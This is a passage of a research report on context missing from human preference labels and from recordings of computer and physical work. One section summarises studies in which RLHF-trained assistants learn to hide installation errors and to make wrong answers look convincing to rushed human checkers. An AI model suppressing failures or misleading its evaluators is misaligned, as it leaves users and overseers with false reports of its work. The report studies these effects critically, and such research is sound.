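If a developer can identify the missing context, they can write it into the prompt. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset that tests whether reward models use such context. Each item has a prompt, two answers and two contexts, and the better answer changes with the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about vitamin C and the history of the Hawaiian pizza suits a student in a nutrition class, while an answer about sales suits one preparing for a business competition.

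The dataset has more than 20,000 entries, in matched pairs. Without a context, no model can do better than chance, and the models the researchers tested scored around 50%. Each context was either a short criterion ("considers the economic impact") or a scenario describing the person and their purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time with a criterion and 75% with a scenario. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on these data reached 98.5% and 96.2%. People who judged 100 items of each form agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

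Models didn't always follow the context they received. In one test, the researchers asked for bad examples and told the models to rate poor answers higher. A small version of Meta's Llama 3 still favoured the better answer in 86.5% of cases on one dataset. Adding a field for context therefore won't help much unless developers also train the reward model to use it.

Pitis and colleagues split a reward model's possible error into two parts, and the total is at most their sum. The first is the error the model would make even if it knew the right context. The second is the error from assuming the wrong context, such as scoring a medical answer as if a doctor had asked when a patient had. If a model judges well once it knows the context, the only remaining problem is identifying the context.

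Guessing the missing context is harder with real votes. The researchers took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Their trained model agreed with 77.2% of the votes when it had no context, and with 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the answers. That gain of nine votes in a thousand could easily be chance. Agreement rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which answer the person chose, but a context written with that knowledge can give the choice away.

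Using several judgements from the same person may work better than guessing about a single one. In one study, researchers invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose as each user would. Their model matched 53% of these choices when it had no information about the user. It matched 64% with a profile inferred from two earlier choices, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the true profile.

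The dataset is strong evidence that stated context can reverse a judgement, because it consists of such cases. But a language model wrote the contexts and answers for the prompts, so the results don't show how often a real annotator's verdict would reverse. Pitis and colleagues call for datasets in which people supply the context.

### The question, the instructions and the working conditions

Annotators can judge the same two answers differently depending on whether they rate each one separately or compare the two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and separately had people compare them in pairs. They then checked, for 500 pairs, whether the answer with the higher rating was also the one people preferred. The two methods gave different results for 59% of the pairs.

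Most of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons involved ties, because annotators could call two answers equal or give them the same rating. In 45% of the pairs, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in only 14% of the pairs, though that is still about one in three of the pairs where both picked a winner.

Some of the conflict between ratings and comparisons is ordinary disagreement between people. One annotator's choices matched the verdict of three others only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called the pair equal. Conflicts were also more common when the answers were close in quality. But people seemed to apply different standards when rating than when comparing. In one case, those comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those rating them marked the dense answer down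 for not following the instructions.

The form of the evaluation also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo because human labels cost too much. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from the same language model. When people judged the results by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the language model's win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the reward model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who doesn't record whether each label came from a rating or a comparison can't tell whether a model is better or was just trained on the same form of feedback used to test it.

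Instructions often let annotators choose their own criteria, particularly when the annotators are experts. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects answers with citations. They analysed 12,249 comparisons of AI answers to scientific questions, in which 102 researchers took part, and controlled for other features such as length. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to be preferred when its sources were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's, and 3.5 points less likely when it had one standard deviation more citations.

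A smaller set of 169 comparisons, judged by people with PhD-level expertise, showed effects in the same directions (+11.7 and −6.5 points). These annotators also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

The annotators could look up the cited papers, but a vote doesn't record whether they did. Someone might prefer fewer citations because several were irrelevant, or because a page full of brackets is tiring to read. A reward model trained on votes cast for either reason could learn to score answers with fewer citations higher. Hou and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, and suggest giving annotators clear rubrics and tools for checking sources.

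Replacing people with AI judges would lose still more. The four models that Hou and colleagues tested had no access to the sources. They marked answers down when the researchers put wrong dates in the references, but they penalised plausible past years more than future years. A judge checking whether the citations were valid would probably do the reverse.

Annotators may also lack the time or training to apply good criteria. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 longer interviews. Of the workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to work accurately. Respondents' median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% said they were paid for time spent waiting for tasks.

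A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and both campaign for better conditions. They also didn't compare the workers' labels with labels made under less pressure, so the survey can't show how many judgements the conditions changed. But if a dataset doesn't record how much time or training workers had, its users can't tell hurried guesses from considered judgements.

### When annotators see only part of the work

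In the cases so far, the annotator knew or felt something that was missing from the reward model. Annotators can also lack information themselves, as when an AI agent does a long task and they see only a summary, a log or the finished product. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what reinforcement learning rewards in this situation. Annotators judge by what they believe happened, so training on their judgements favours whatever behaviour looks best to them, which may not be the behaviour that works best.

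An assistant that installs software, for example, can run the installation normally and let the log show any errors, run it with error messages suppressed, or do nothing. An empty log might then mean that the assistant did nothing or that it hid a failure.

Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4, because nobody knows to fix it. Doing nothing is worth 0. Installing normally is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1 on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0.

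The annotator can't tell whether an empty log conceals a failure. If they think the probability that it does is p, the log looks worth −4p, and suppressing errors looks worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4p) = 2 − 2p. At p = 0.2 this is 1.6, compared with 1 for the normal installation. Whenever p is below 0.5, hiding errors gets more reward, so the assistant learns to do it even without a plan to deceive anyone. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning behaviour that scores better because people overestimate it more.

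Making annotators more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem. In another of their examples, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and a distrustful annotator assumes it was never run. The assistant learns to print a long log as proof, though the user would rather not read one. They call this overjustification, which means accepting a worse result so that people underestimate the work less. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the annotator observes, and training prefers a worse behaviour to the best one, the preferred behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

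A record of what each annotator could see would help, but only in some cases. Lang and colleagues tested a training method that accounts for the annotator's limited view and beliefs. It found the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the feedback can't show how much people would mind the suppression. To use the method, a developer would also have to find out separately what annotators believe when they see an empty log.

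An experiment with human evaluators found a similar gap between how correct outputs seemed and how correct they were. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program to judge whether the output was correct.

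Training raised people's approval of the models' answers by 6 to 9 percentage points and of their programs by 14 points, but it hardly increased how often the outputs were correct. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, people's approval of the wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. The trained models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence.

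A model can learn to pass an evaluator's quick check without doing the task well. In one study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that training for approval can make mistakes harder to spot. It doesn't show that rushed labelling caused the problem, or that a longer time limit would have prevented it, because the limits applied to the people who checked the results, not to those whose judgements supplied the reward. The models used are small and old by current standards, and a more capable model could presumably make a wrong answer even more convincing.

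### When is disagreement only noise?

Annotators also disagree because they misread, get tired or don't much care. Siththaranjan and colleagues count these lapses as hidden context because their causes are unrecorded, but knowing about a lapse wouldn't help anyone write a better response. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes a more practical distinction between systematic variation, which a model could learn, and random variation, which it couldn't.

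Many real disagreements between annotators look systematic. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts examples by the cause of disagreement and finds disputes over formatting, the reader's assumed background and goals, taste, and whether and how to refuse a request. Developers sometimes remove such disagreements from their datasets. The released version of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, excludes examples on which annotators strongly disagreed. This removes some careless labels, but also the prompts most likely to need more context.

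A single vote from each person can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. If annotators split evenly between A and B, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and half B. Asking the same people again would help, because indifferent people would switch more often than those with strong preferences. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgements after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their "much better" verdicts were more consistent than their "slightly better" ones, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" verdicts. Ten people are too few to set a general rule, but repeating a sample of judgements takes little work. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time people take to choose as another clue.

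If the disagreement is mostly noise, simple aggregation works well. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each output independently, the reward model ranks outputs by their average value. Variation from slips and moods may be close to this. The Pell Grant example doesn't fit, because income changes the value of information about the grant far more than it changes the value of other advice.

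Simple aggregation also has advantages when people really differ. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda's rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, though critics reply that this rewards blandness. If strong feelings were given more weight, a small group with extreme preferences could decide what everyone receives. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if every hidden context favours the same one of two outputs, a single reward model trained on unlimited pooled data will favour it too.

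That guarantee is weaker in practice. A real reward model scores all outputs with one shared set of parameters, so improving its fit to some comparisons can worsen its fit to others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that simple reward models of this kind can score one answer higher even when every annotator prefers the other.

How much harm the averaging does also depends on what information the finished system will have. An assistant that can see the customer's history, or ask about it, could send Draft A to the busy clerk and Draft B to the old customer, but pooled votes would never teach it to do that. Without that information, an assistant has to send everyone the same email, and Draft B is a reasonable choice because nobody ranked it last.

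## What is missing from recordings of computer work?

A vote for Draft B shows which email an annotator preferred, but not how anyone would write it. A recording of the accountant's screen would show the drafting, the lookups and the corrections. Several groups published large collections of such recordings in 2025 and 2026. Much of this detail is lost before a model trains on the recordings, and some of what guides office work never appears on a screen.

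### What the main collections keep

This report has already discussed two of the collections, OpenCUA, from Wang and colleagues, and *CUA-Suite*. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses still images from the CUA-Suite recordings, in which annotators had labelled 3.56 million buttons, menus and other elements by hand. The resulting dataset, GroundCUA, trains models to find things on a screen, which is only part of finishing a task. *ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines human demonstrations with recordings of programs that explore software at random. *WebChain* (Fan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 31,725 sessions on 428 websites. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) describes recordings that the two groups made to train an agent that sees only screenshots and acts only through mouse and keyboard.

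| | OpenCUA | CUA-Suite and GroundCUA | ScaleCUA | WebChain | Qwen-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who recorded | Students, crowd workers, annotation companies | Staff of a data-labelling vendor | Random-exploration programs; human experts | Annotators | Annotators |
| Tasks | Self-chosen, from about 200 suggested applications and sites | Designed by the annotators | None for the programs; assigned to the experts | Assigned, written by a model | Realistic workflows; who chose them is not stated |
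| Machine | Annotators' own | Not stated | Isolated environments | Live websites; machine not stated | Personalised desktops; owner not stated |
| Video | Yes, later reduced to stills | Yes, 30 frames a second; GroundCUA keeps only stills | No, screenshots | No, screenshots | Screenshots |
| Input events | Mouse and keyboard signals | Clicks, drags, scrolls, keystrokes, pointer paths | Actions | Actions, with positions and times | Mouse and keyboard actions |
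| Interface structure | Accessibility tree | Hand-labelled elements on stills | Accessibility trees or page structure, with gaps estimated by software | Page structure and accessibility tree | None listed |
| Reasons | Model-written | Model-written; none in GroundCUA | Model-written | Model-written | Model-written |
| Errors | Allowed, then marked and skipped in training | No rule stated; the video is uncut | No rule in the main text | No rule stated | Recoveries from errors included |

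None of these collections reports a spoken or written reason from the person who did the work. Where a dataset includes reasons, a model wrote them after seeing the recording. *CUA-Suite* has the most text of this kind, averaging 497 words per step.

The recordings are also short. The CUA-Suite videos total about 55 hours for roughly 10,000 tasks, or 20 seconds per task. A WebChain session averages ten actions in 64 seconds, and OpenCUA's annotators completed about ten tasks an hour. By contrast, a typical task in *GDPval* takes a professional seven hours. Someone can rename a folder in 20 seconds, but needs longer to read a colleague's message, check it against a delivery record and decide that the message was wrong.

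In some of this work, an "expert" is someone trained to use the software, who may not know the profession it serves. About 70 people worked on the CUA-Suite recordings. All had at least a bachelor's degree in a technical field and had labelled data before. They received training on the software they used, which included GnuCash, an accounting program, and FreeCAD, which engineers use for design. But someone can know every menu in GnuCash without knowing when an accountant would avoid issuing a credit note.

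### How a recording becomes a trajectory

Suppose the furniture firm's delivery note had arrived as a long PDF instead of on paper. The accountant scrolls down in three bursts, stops for half a minute at a line about the cracked desk, and reads on to the signature at the bottom. The accountant then returns to the invoice and changes 8 to 7. This time the important fact is on the screen, and the video contains it. Wang and colleagues would put it through the same five steps as the earlier invoice recording:

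1. A program groups the raw signals into actions. Scrolls in one direction merge into one scroll with the total distance, so the three bursts could become a single action with no sign of where the accountant stopped.
2. The program drops the path of each mouse movement, even if the accountant followed the line with the pointer while reading.
3. It pairs each action with one still image from just before the action. The image for the scroll shows the top of the PDF, and the image for the return to the invoice shows the bottom. The line about the cracked desk was in the middle, so it may not appear in any image.
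4. It adds a final image and an action that marks the end of the task.
5. A language model rewrites the annotator's description of the goal to make it more precise, checks each step and writes reasoning for it.

The finished trajectories average 18.6 steps. In the PDF example, the trajectory would show someone scrolling through a document and changing a number. Processing would have hidden a piece of context that the original recording captured.

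The half-minute of reading would also disappear. OpenCUA's list of permitted actions includes "wait", but the published shares of the other actions across 41,428 tasks add up to 100%. Pauses are hard to interpret, since the person may have been reading, thinking or waiting for a page to load, but WebChain's timestamps would at least let a researcher find the long ones and look at what was on the screen.

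*CUA-Suite* keeps the continuous video and the pointer's path, and describes them as a superset that can be converted into other formats without losing any recorded signal. The video would preserve the line in the PDF. But when the CUA-Suite team tested existing models on the recordings, they also reduced the video to stills, using the frame halfway in time between one action and the next so that the pointer's position wouldn't give away the answer. That frame would show the line about the desk only by chance.

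Some of this compression is probably harmless. An agent that clicks by naming a position on the screen doesn't need the path the pointer took to get there. But *CUA-Suite* argues that paths would help agents that steer the pointer continuously and have to slow down near small targets. To find out how much the missing frames matter, researchers could train the same model once on video and once on stills from the same recordings. *CUA-Suite* leaves this comparison to future work.

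Wang and colleagues found that the compressed pairs of images and actions taught a model very little by themselves. A model trained directly on 27,000 trajectories completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of desktop work. With model-written reasoning and other changes to the training, a model trained on the same number of trajectories completed 18.5%. The reasoning text may have restored some of what compression removed or supplied knowledge the recordings never contained.

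A trajectory also records only one way of doing each step. To reopen a closed browser tab, for example, someone can press a shortcut or use the history menu. When Wang and colleagues built a test from 100 of their recordings, they had to add other acceptable actions at each step by hand, because otherwise the test would have marked good alternatives as wrong.

### Mistakes, repairs and abandoned attempts

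Wang and colleagues object to requiring error-free demonstrations because a model also needs to learn how to recover from mistakes. A model that imitates people will make its own mistakes, and each one can lead to a screen that appears in no error-free demonstration. On-policy correction addresses the same problem.

The method keeps the mistake in the record without teaching the model to repeat it. A language model compares the screen before and after each action. If the action was wrong or redundant, the language model explains why, and training skips that step. A model can then use the explanation when it writes the reasoning for the next step. In the invoice case, training wouldn't reward typing 6, but it could reward identifying the 6 as a mistake and replacing it with 7. Editing out the mistake to make a perfect demonstration would also have removed the correction.

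The reviewer can still misjudge a step because it works from the screen and the stated goal. The accountant opened the credit-note form while considering the firm's usual procedure, and closed it after rejecting that procedure. This step looks redundant because it changed nothing on the invoice, but a model might learn more from the accountant's decision than from a typing error.

The theory of imitation gives good reason to expect that keeping the mistakes helps, but it isn't clear how much. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues found that success on OSWorld was 15.3% with their reflective reasoning and 11.5% with a shorter style. They suggest that the model had become better at correcting itself. But the experiment varied the reasoning text, not whether the demonstrations contained errors. None of the paper's ablations, which remove one ingredient at a time, tests a model trained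 on the same tasks with the errors cut out.

Abandoned attempts are harder to keep than small mistakes. OpenCUA's recordings stay on the annotator's computer until the annotator reviews and uploads them. Someone who gives up halfway has little reason to upload the recording, particularly when a checker may reject it. Yet an abandoned attempt can show which approach doesn't work, or when a sensible person stops trying. OpenCUA's format already lets a task end in "failure", so a project could store such attempts without a new tool.

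### What an assigned task leaves out

Fan and colleagues generate WebChain's tasks with a language model. They first list each website's features, such as filters and sorting options, so that the model doesn't generate impossible tasks. One task is to search Amazon for a 4K television from a particular maker, released in 2023 and priced under $300, and sort the results by popularity. An annotator then carries out the task on the live site.

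Someone actually buying a television would know how big the room is, what the rest of the household wants and whether the budget could stretch to $320, and might decide to keep the old one. The annotator knows only the sentence describing the task. A better recorder wouldn't capture these considerations, because the task involved no real room, household or budget. Even a perfect recording of an assigned task would show only how the annotator used the filters, with no decision about whether they were the right ones.

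Office tasks depend even more on what came before them. The accountant corrected the invoice because of past experience with the customer's payments office and a call from the manager. Some expectations were also unwritten, such as whether the colleague who drafted the invoice would want to be told about the mistake. A data collector who assigned the task "change the quantity to seven" would have made all the important decisions before recording started.

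Letting people choose their own tasks brings recordings closer to ordinary work, but a task chosen for a dataset still differs from one a person has to do. Wang and colleagues limited how many tasks could use each application, encouraged complex workflows, and offered YouTube tutorials to people who needed ideas. They also asked everyone to describe goals in English and to use English settings and software where possible. Native Chinese speakers provided about 86% of the accepted uploads, so many annotators were probably not working as they usually do, even on their own computers.

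Preparing the data can also remove the need to judge whether a request makes sense. In OpenCUA, a model turns vague goals into precise ones. For reinforcement learning, the *Qwen-CUA* team removed ambiguous and infeasible tasks, then ran each remaining task eight times and kept those the agent completed at least once but not every time. This makes training efficient, because an agent learns little from a task it always fails. But a request at work may be ambiguous, out of date or a mistake, and the right response may be to ask a question or leave the task undone.

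Liu and colleagues left out an existing set of refusal examples because they feared that a model trained on it would give up too readily and complete fewer tasks. All three of their models then scored zero on the refusal part of OSWorld-G, a test of finding elements on a screen. Declining to click is much simpler than declining to send an invoice, but the result suggests that a model won't necessarily learn when to stop from examples of people completing tasks.

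### Does a personalised desktop help?

*Qwen-CUA* recorded people in personalised desktop environments because many real tasks depend on a user's own files, history, preferences and settings. A person asked to "send the usual invoice" can't tell which one is meant on a freshly installed machine, but can look it up on a desktop that contains last month's invoices, and that search becomes part of the demonstration. The paper reports that these recordings were longer than recordings of isolated operations and included more movement between applications, more recovery from errors and more checking of the finished result.

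The main text of *Qwen-CUA* contains no experiment that trains the same model with and without the personalised recordings. It does report scores on MyPCBench, a test whose tasks involve one user's files, accounts and history. Qwen-CUA scored 58.7, compared with 51.6 for the baseline model, Qwen3.7. However, this 7-point gain was the smallest across the seven capability tests. The score rose by 13 points on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, and by 29 on a test of scientific software.

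The scores neither confirm nor refute the argument for personalised desktops. If the personalised recordings had been the main source of improvement, we might expect the largest gain on the personalised test. But the team also changed the practice tasks, the other training data and the amount of visual history, and some tests leave more room for improvement than others.

ScaleCUA, however, provides some evidence that recordings can be useful without a real user's files and history. More than 15,000 of its 19,000 trajectories come from programs that explored software at random. These trajectories have no user, history or purpose, yet Liu and colleagues report that they helped their agents to plan. Random exploration can show which menu opens a settings window, which doesn't depend on who owns the computer, but not which invoice is the usual one. Personalised recordings are likely to be worth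 their extra cost mainly for tasks where a person's files and history determine what they should do.

### Missing in training or missing in use?

An agent can get the furniture invoice wrong because it has no access to the delivery note. A firm can fix this by giving it the note. An agent that has the note can still fail to account for its effect on the quantity, perhaps because its training lacked this context. Fixing that may require new demonstrations in which people consult such documents.

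One test of whether the agent lacks only the note or also the training to use it is to give it the note and run the task again. If it now bills for seven desks, this task didn't require recording more context for training. Current models are trained on a lot of web text about invoices and may already be able to connect the note to the bill. If the agent opens the note and still bills for eight, better access alone won't solve the problem.

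This distinction also affects what is worth recording. The fact that one customer's payments office holds back mismatched invoices is useful to the furniture firm's agent, and the firm can supply it in a file, but it would be of little use in training agents at other firms. Those agents could learn to check a customer's records before choosing between a correction and a credit note, but only from recordings in which such records exist.

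Training with complete context can create a different weakness. If every demonstration includes the delivery note, none shows what to do when the note is missing. *Qwen-CUA* describes practice tasks for this situation, in which a program simulates the user and provides some of the necessary facts only if the agent asks. Credit depends on the final state of the computer, so a question helps only if it leads to the right result. The main text doesn't report results for these tasks separately, so it doesn't show how much the agent's questioning improved.

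Scores on harder tests are consistent with context being a large problem, but they don't establish it. Qwen-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer everyday and professional workflows and includes simulated users, it fully completed only 18.5%, and its average score with partial credit was 48.4%. The newer tasks took it an average of 219 turns, so it had many more chances to fail for other reasons. The MyPCBench scores don't establish it either, because the agents worked with the user's files present and there was no matching run without them.

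Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a much smaller kind of context, training versions of a model that saw the latest one, three or five screenshots. Seeing several worked substantially better than seeing one, but five were only slightly better than three. Each version had the same number of screenshots in training and in use, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training on more screenshots from the effect of seeing more in use. It also covers only the last few moments of a task, whereas the accountant relied on something that had happened months earlier.

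Greater access can lower performance if an agent hasn't learned to use it. When the *Qwen-CUA* team gave its agent a command line, which is a quicker way to reach files, the average number of turns on MyPCBench tasks fell from 64 to 49, but the agent's score also fell, from 58.7 to 55.1. The team thinks the agent hadn't learned when to switch between the command line and the screen. An agent suddenly given a year of the accountant's email might have similar trouble, though a command line is a tool rather than information about the workplace.

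To separate the two gaps, researchers could train one agent on recordings with the surrounding emails and files, and another on the same recordings without them. They could then test both agents with and without the emails and files. If both agents did equally well when given them, the training recordings could omit them. If only the first agent benefited, the recordings would need to include them.

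Many failures happen because the agent picks the wrong place on the screen, not because it lacks context. In *CUA-Suite*, people checked 576 steps proposed by OpenCUA's 32-billion-parameter model in professional software. The model chose the right kind of action 86% of the time, but when it had to point to something on the screen, it picked the right place only 52% of the time. These pointing errors affected 177 of the 244 wrong steps. Giving the model the accountant's email history wouldn't have helped it find the right button. Newer agents such as Qwen-CUA do much better on everyday desktop tasks, and as pointing errors become rarer, missing context will probably account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

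## What is missing from recordings of physical skill?

Someone pushing a plug into a socket feels it catch, slide and settle, but a camera doesn't record most of this. Much of the missing information is the bodily kind of tacit knowledge. Recordings of computer work lose little by leaving out force, because a mouse click has the same effect however hard someone presses the button.

### Three ways to record hands at work

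In remote control, a person steers a robot, often by moving a "leader" arm that the robot copies. A hand-held gripper is a robot's gripper on a handle, usually with a camera, that people can use to record without a robot. *RDT2* describes a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of recordings from such a device. A head-mounted camera films people using their own hands.

*Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, 2025) lists what each device takes away from the person. A hand-held gripper replaces the fingers with two simple jaws some distance from the hand. A leader arm also bends in fewer ways than a human arm. Having a second robot copy the leader adds a delay, puts the work further from the person's eyes and, in the system used in the study, removes touch.

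| | Remote control | Hand-held gripper | Head-mounted camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person feels | Often nothing at the robot's fingers | Forces that travel through the handle | Everything the fingers touch |
| What the file usually contains | Camera images, joint positions, commands | Camera images, the gripper's path and opening | Video and estimated hand positions |
| What the person sensed but the file lacks | Gaze, sound | Force, slip, sound, gaze, body position | Force, slip, texture, gaze, body position |
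| What the person couldn't sense either | Force, slip and texture, unless the controls reproduce them | Texture and slight slips at the gripper's tips | Nothing |

Head-mounted video loses more information when researchers convert it into actions for a robot. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces both hands to 16 numbers at each moment. Each hand gets three for position, four for orientation and one for how far it is open. The paper estimates this last number mainly from the gap between thumb and index finger. A hand gripping a steel mug tightly and a hand holding it loosely would give the same numbers.

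The video also leaves out corrections that people make before anything visibly moves. Fingertips detect the start of a slip, and people tighten their grip in time to stop it, so the video shows only a steady hand. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, cite experiments in which people with anaesthetised fingertips gripped objects much harder than necessary, dropped them more often and relied more on sight.

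### Two identical pictures of a plug

Suppose a person is pushing a two-pin plug into a socket whose holes have sloping rims. The body of the plug hides the pins from the camera. When the pins are half a millimetre too far to one side, the slopes on that side push them back towards the holes. The person feels this and moves the plug in the direction of the push, which is right if the pins are too far left and left if they are too far right.

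These two positions are 1 millimetre apart. If the model receives an image 224 pixels wide that covers 45 centimetres of the table, each pixel covers about 2 millimetres. The two pictures can therefore be identical, even though the sideways forces point in opposite directions.

A clone trained without force data can only learn the average behaviour for that picture. If both cases are equally common, a clone that outputs one of the two movements will go the wrong way half the time, and one that outputs their average will push straight ahead and jam the plug. A sensor that measured only the direction of the sideways force could tell the two cases apart.

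*HapticWorld* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a robot wiping a whiteboard. Once the eraser touches the board, pressing harder barely changes the image. The eraser stops at the surface, but the operator commands a position beyond it, and the gap between the two largely determines the force. If the arm pushes with 1 newton for every millimetre of gap, a command 2 millimetres beyond the surface produces 2 newtons and a command 10 millimetres beyond it produces 10, though the eraser is in the same place both times.

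A remote-control file that stores commands contains some information about how hard the operator pressed. But the model has to predict those commands, and the file may contain no observation that explains why the operator pressed harder at one moment than another. A video of a human hand contains neither the commands nor the force.

### The same demonstrations with and without touch

Researchers can measure how much a missing sense hurts a model's performance by recording that sense and training two models on the same demonstrations, one with it and one without. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) did this with pressure-sensitive pads on a robot's fingers, and also varied whether the model received images from a camera on the robot's wrist.

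*Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a soft fingertip containing a camera that films how the fingertip's surface deforms. In *Touch2Trace* (2026), a robot hand followed a cable with its fingers. The table shows how often the robots succeeded.

| Task | Demonstrations | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug, no wrist camera (Yang) | 202 | 9/60 (15%) | 28/60 (47%) |
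| Inserting a plug, with wrist camera (Yang) | 202 | 20/60 (33%) | 30/60 (50%) |
| Taking a marker from an opaque bag, no wrist camera (Yang) | 203 | 13/60 (22%) | 49/60 (82%) |
| Taking a marker from an opaque bag, with wrist camera (Yang) | 203 | 30/60 (50%) | 43/60 (72%) |
| Putting a straw through a lid, with wrist camera (Yang) | 209 | 26/60 (43%) | 39/60 (65%) |
| Placing a rigid block, with wrist camera (Yang) | 208, including some with a sponge | 15/25 (60%) | 15/25 (60%) |
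| Turning and inserting a test tube (Qin) | Not stated | 14/30 (47%) | 23/30 (77%) |
| Inserting a peg, raw touch images (Qin) | Not stated | 20/30 (67%) | 20/30 (67%) |
| Inserting a peg, all touch signals (Qin) | Not stated | 20/30 (67%) | 23/30 (77%) |
| Tracing 10 cm of cable (Touch2Trace) | 4 | 67% | 100% |

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, touch helped most when the cameras couldn't see the contact. It raised success with the opaque bag by 60 percentage points without a wrist camera, but by only 22 points with one. The 60-point gain is clear, but the 22-point gain could be chance. Touch made no difference with the rigid block, which the cameras could see well. Even with both touch and a wrist camera, the robot failed half the time, so the lack of touch wasn't its only problem. Yang and colleagues used only one robot, one type of sensor and one training run for each condition.

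Recording touch isn't enough if the model can't use the signal. Qin and colleagues found that raw images from inside the fingertip didn't help at all with the peg. They calculated other signals from the same images, including the depth of each dent and how far dots printed in the soft surface moved sideways. With all of these, success across their three tasks rose from 58% without touch to 79%. It reached 88% when they also used an encoder trained in advance on touch data and a better way of combining touch with vision.

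A model can also come to depend on a sense that is later missing. *FELT* (2026) reports 40% success at inserting a tube with vision alone and 55% with touch. When the touch signal was replaced with zeros, the model trained with touch fell to 20%. In that condition it did worse than the vision-only model on three of four tasks, with 20 trials for each. A developer who trains with touch therefore needs either touch sensors on every robot or a method that uses them only in training. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trains a model with touch that then works from images alone. It succeeded 77.5% of the time on four simulated tasks, but moving the camera lowered its success by 19 points.

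Sometimes touch alone is nearly enough. When *DexTac* (2026) removed vision from a robot handling a syringe, successes fell only from 18 to 17 out of 20 in a version where the fingers stayed on the syringe throughout. In another version, they fell from 17 to 10.

### Sound and gaze

Leaving out sound also seems to hurt performance, though the evidence is thinner. *MicCheck* (2025) fitted a cheap clip-on microphone to a gripper and trained models on the same data with and without sound. The model without sound often let objects slip. With sound, a robot unplugged a connector every time, a task that makes a distinctive noise, but the researchers didn't test that task without sound. *Audio-VLA* (2025) also found that removing sound worsened performance, both in simulation and on a real robot. Contact sounds gave its model information about friction while wiping and about weight while scooping.

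Gaze could show which part of a scene matters. In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while steering a robot through a headset. They trained a model to predict where a person would look and to process that spot in fine detail and the rest of the image coarsely. They compared it in simulation with a model that processed the whole image in fine detail, using 100 demonstrations per task. The gaze model succeeded more often at threading a needle (92% vs. 84%) and pouring from a test tube (92% vs. 68%), but less often at inserting a peg (32% vs. 40%).

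On a real robot, gaze did not clearly improve the success rate. With 60 demonstrations of dropping a ball through a hoop, the model succeeded 62% of the time with gaze and 64% without it. With 78 demonstrations of inserting a toothbrush into a hole, it succeeded 18% of the time with gaze and 24% without. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so these differences could be due to chance. Gaze mainly made the model more efficient, since it processed 20 patches of each image instead of 324.

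The device used for recording can also change where people look. Ishida and colleagues had eight people move cutlery with their bare hands, a hand-held gripper, a leader arm, and a robot that copied the leader arm. People using their bare hands looked mostly at the cutlery or where it was going, but when they controlled the robot, they looked more at its gripper.

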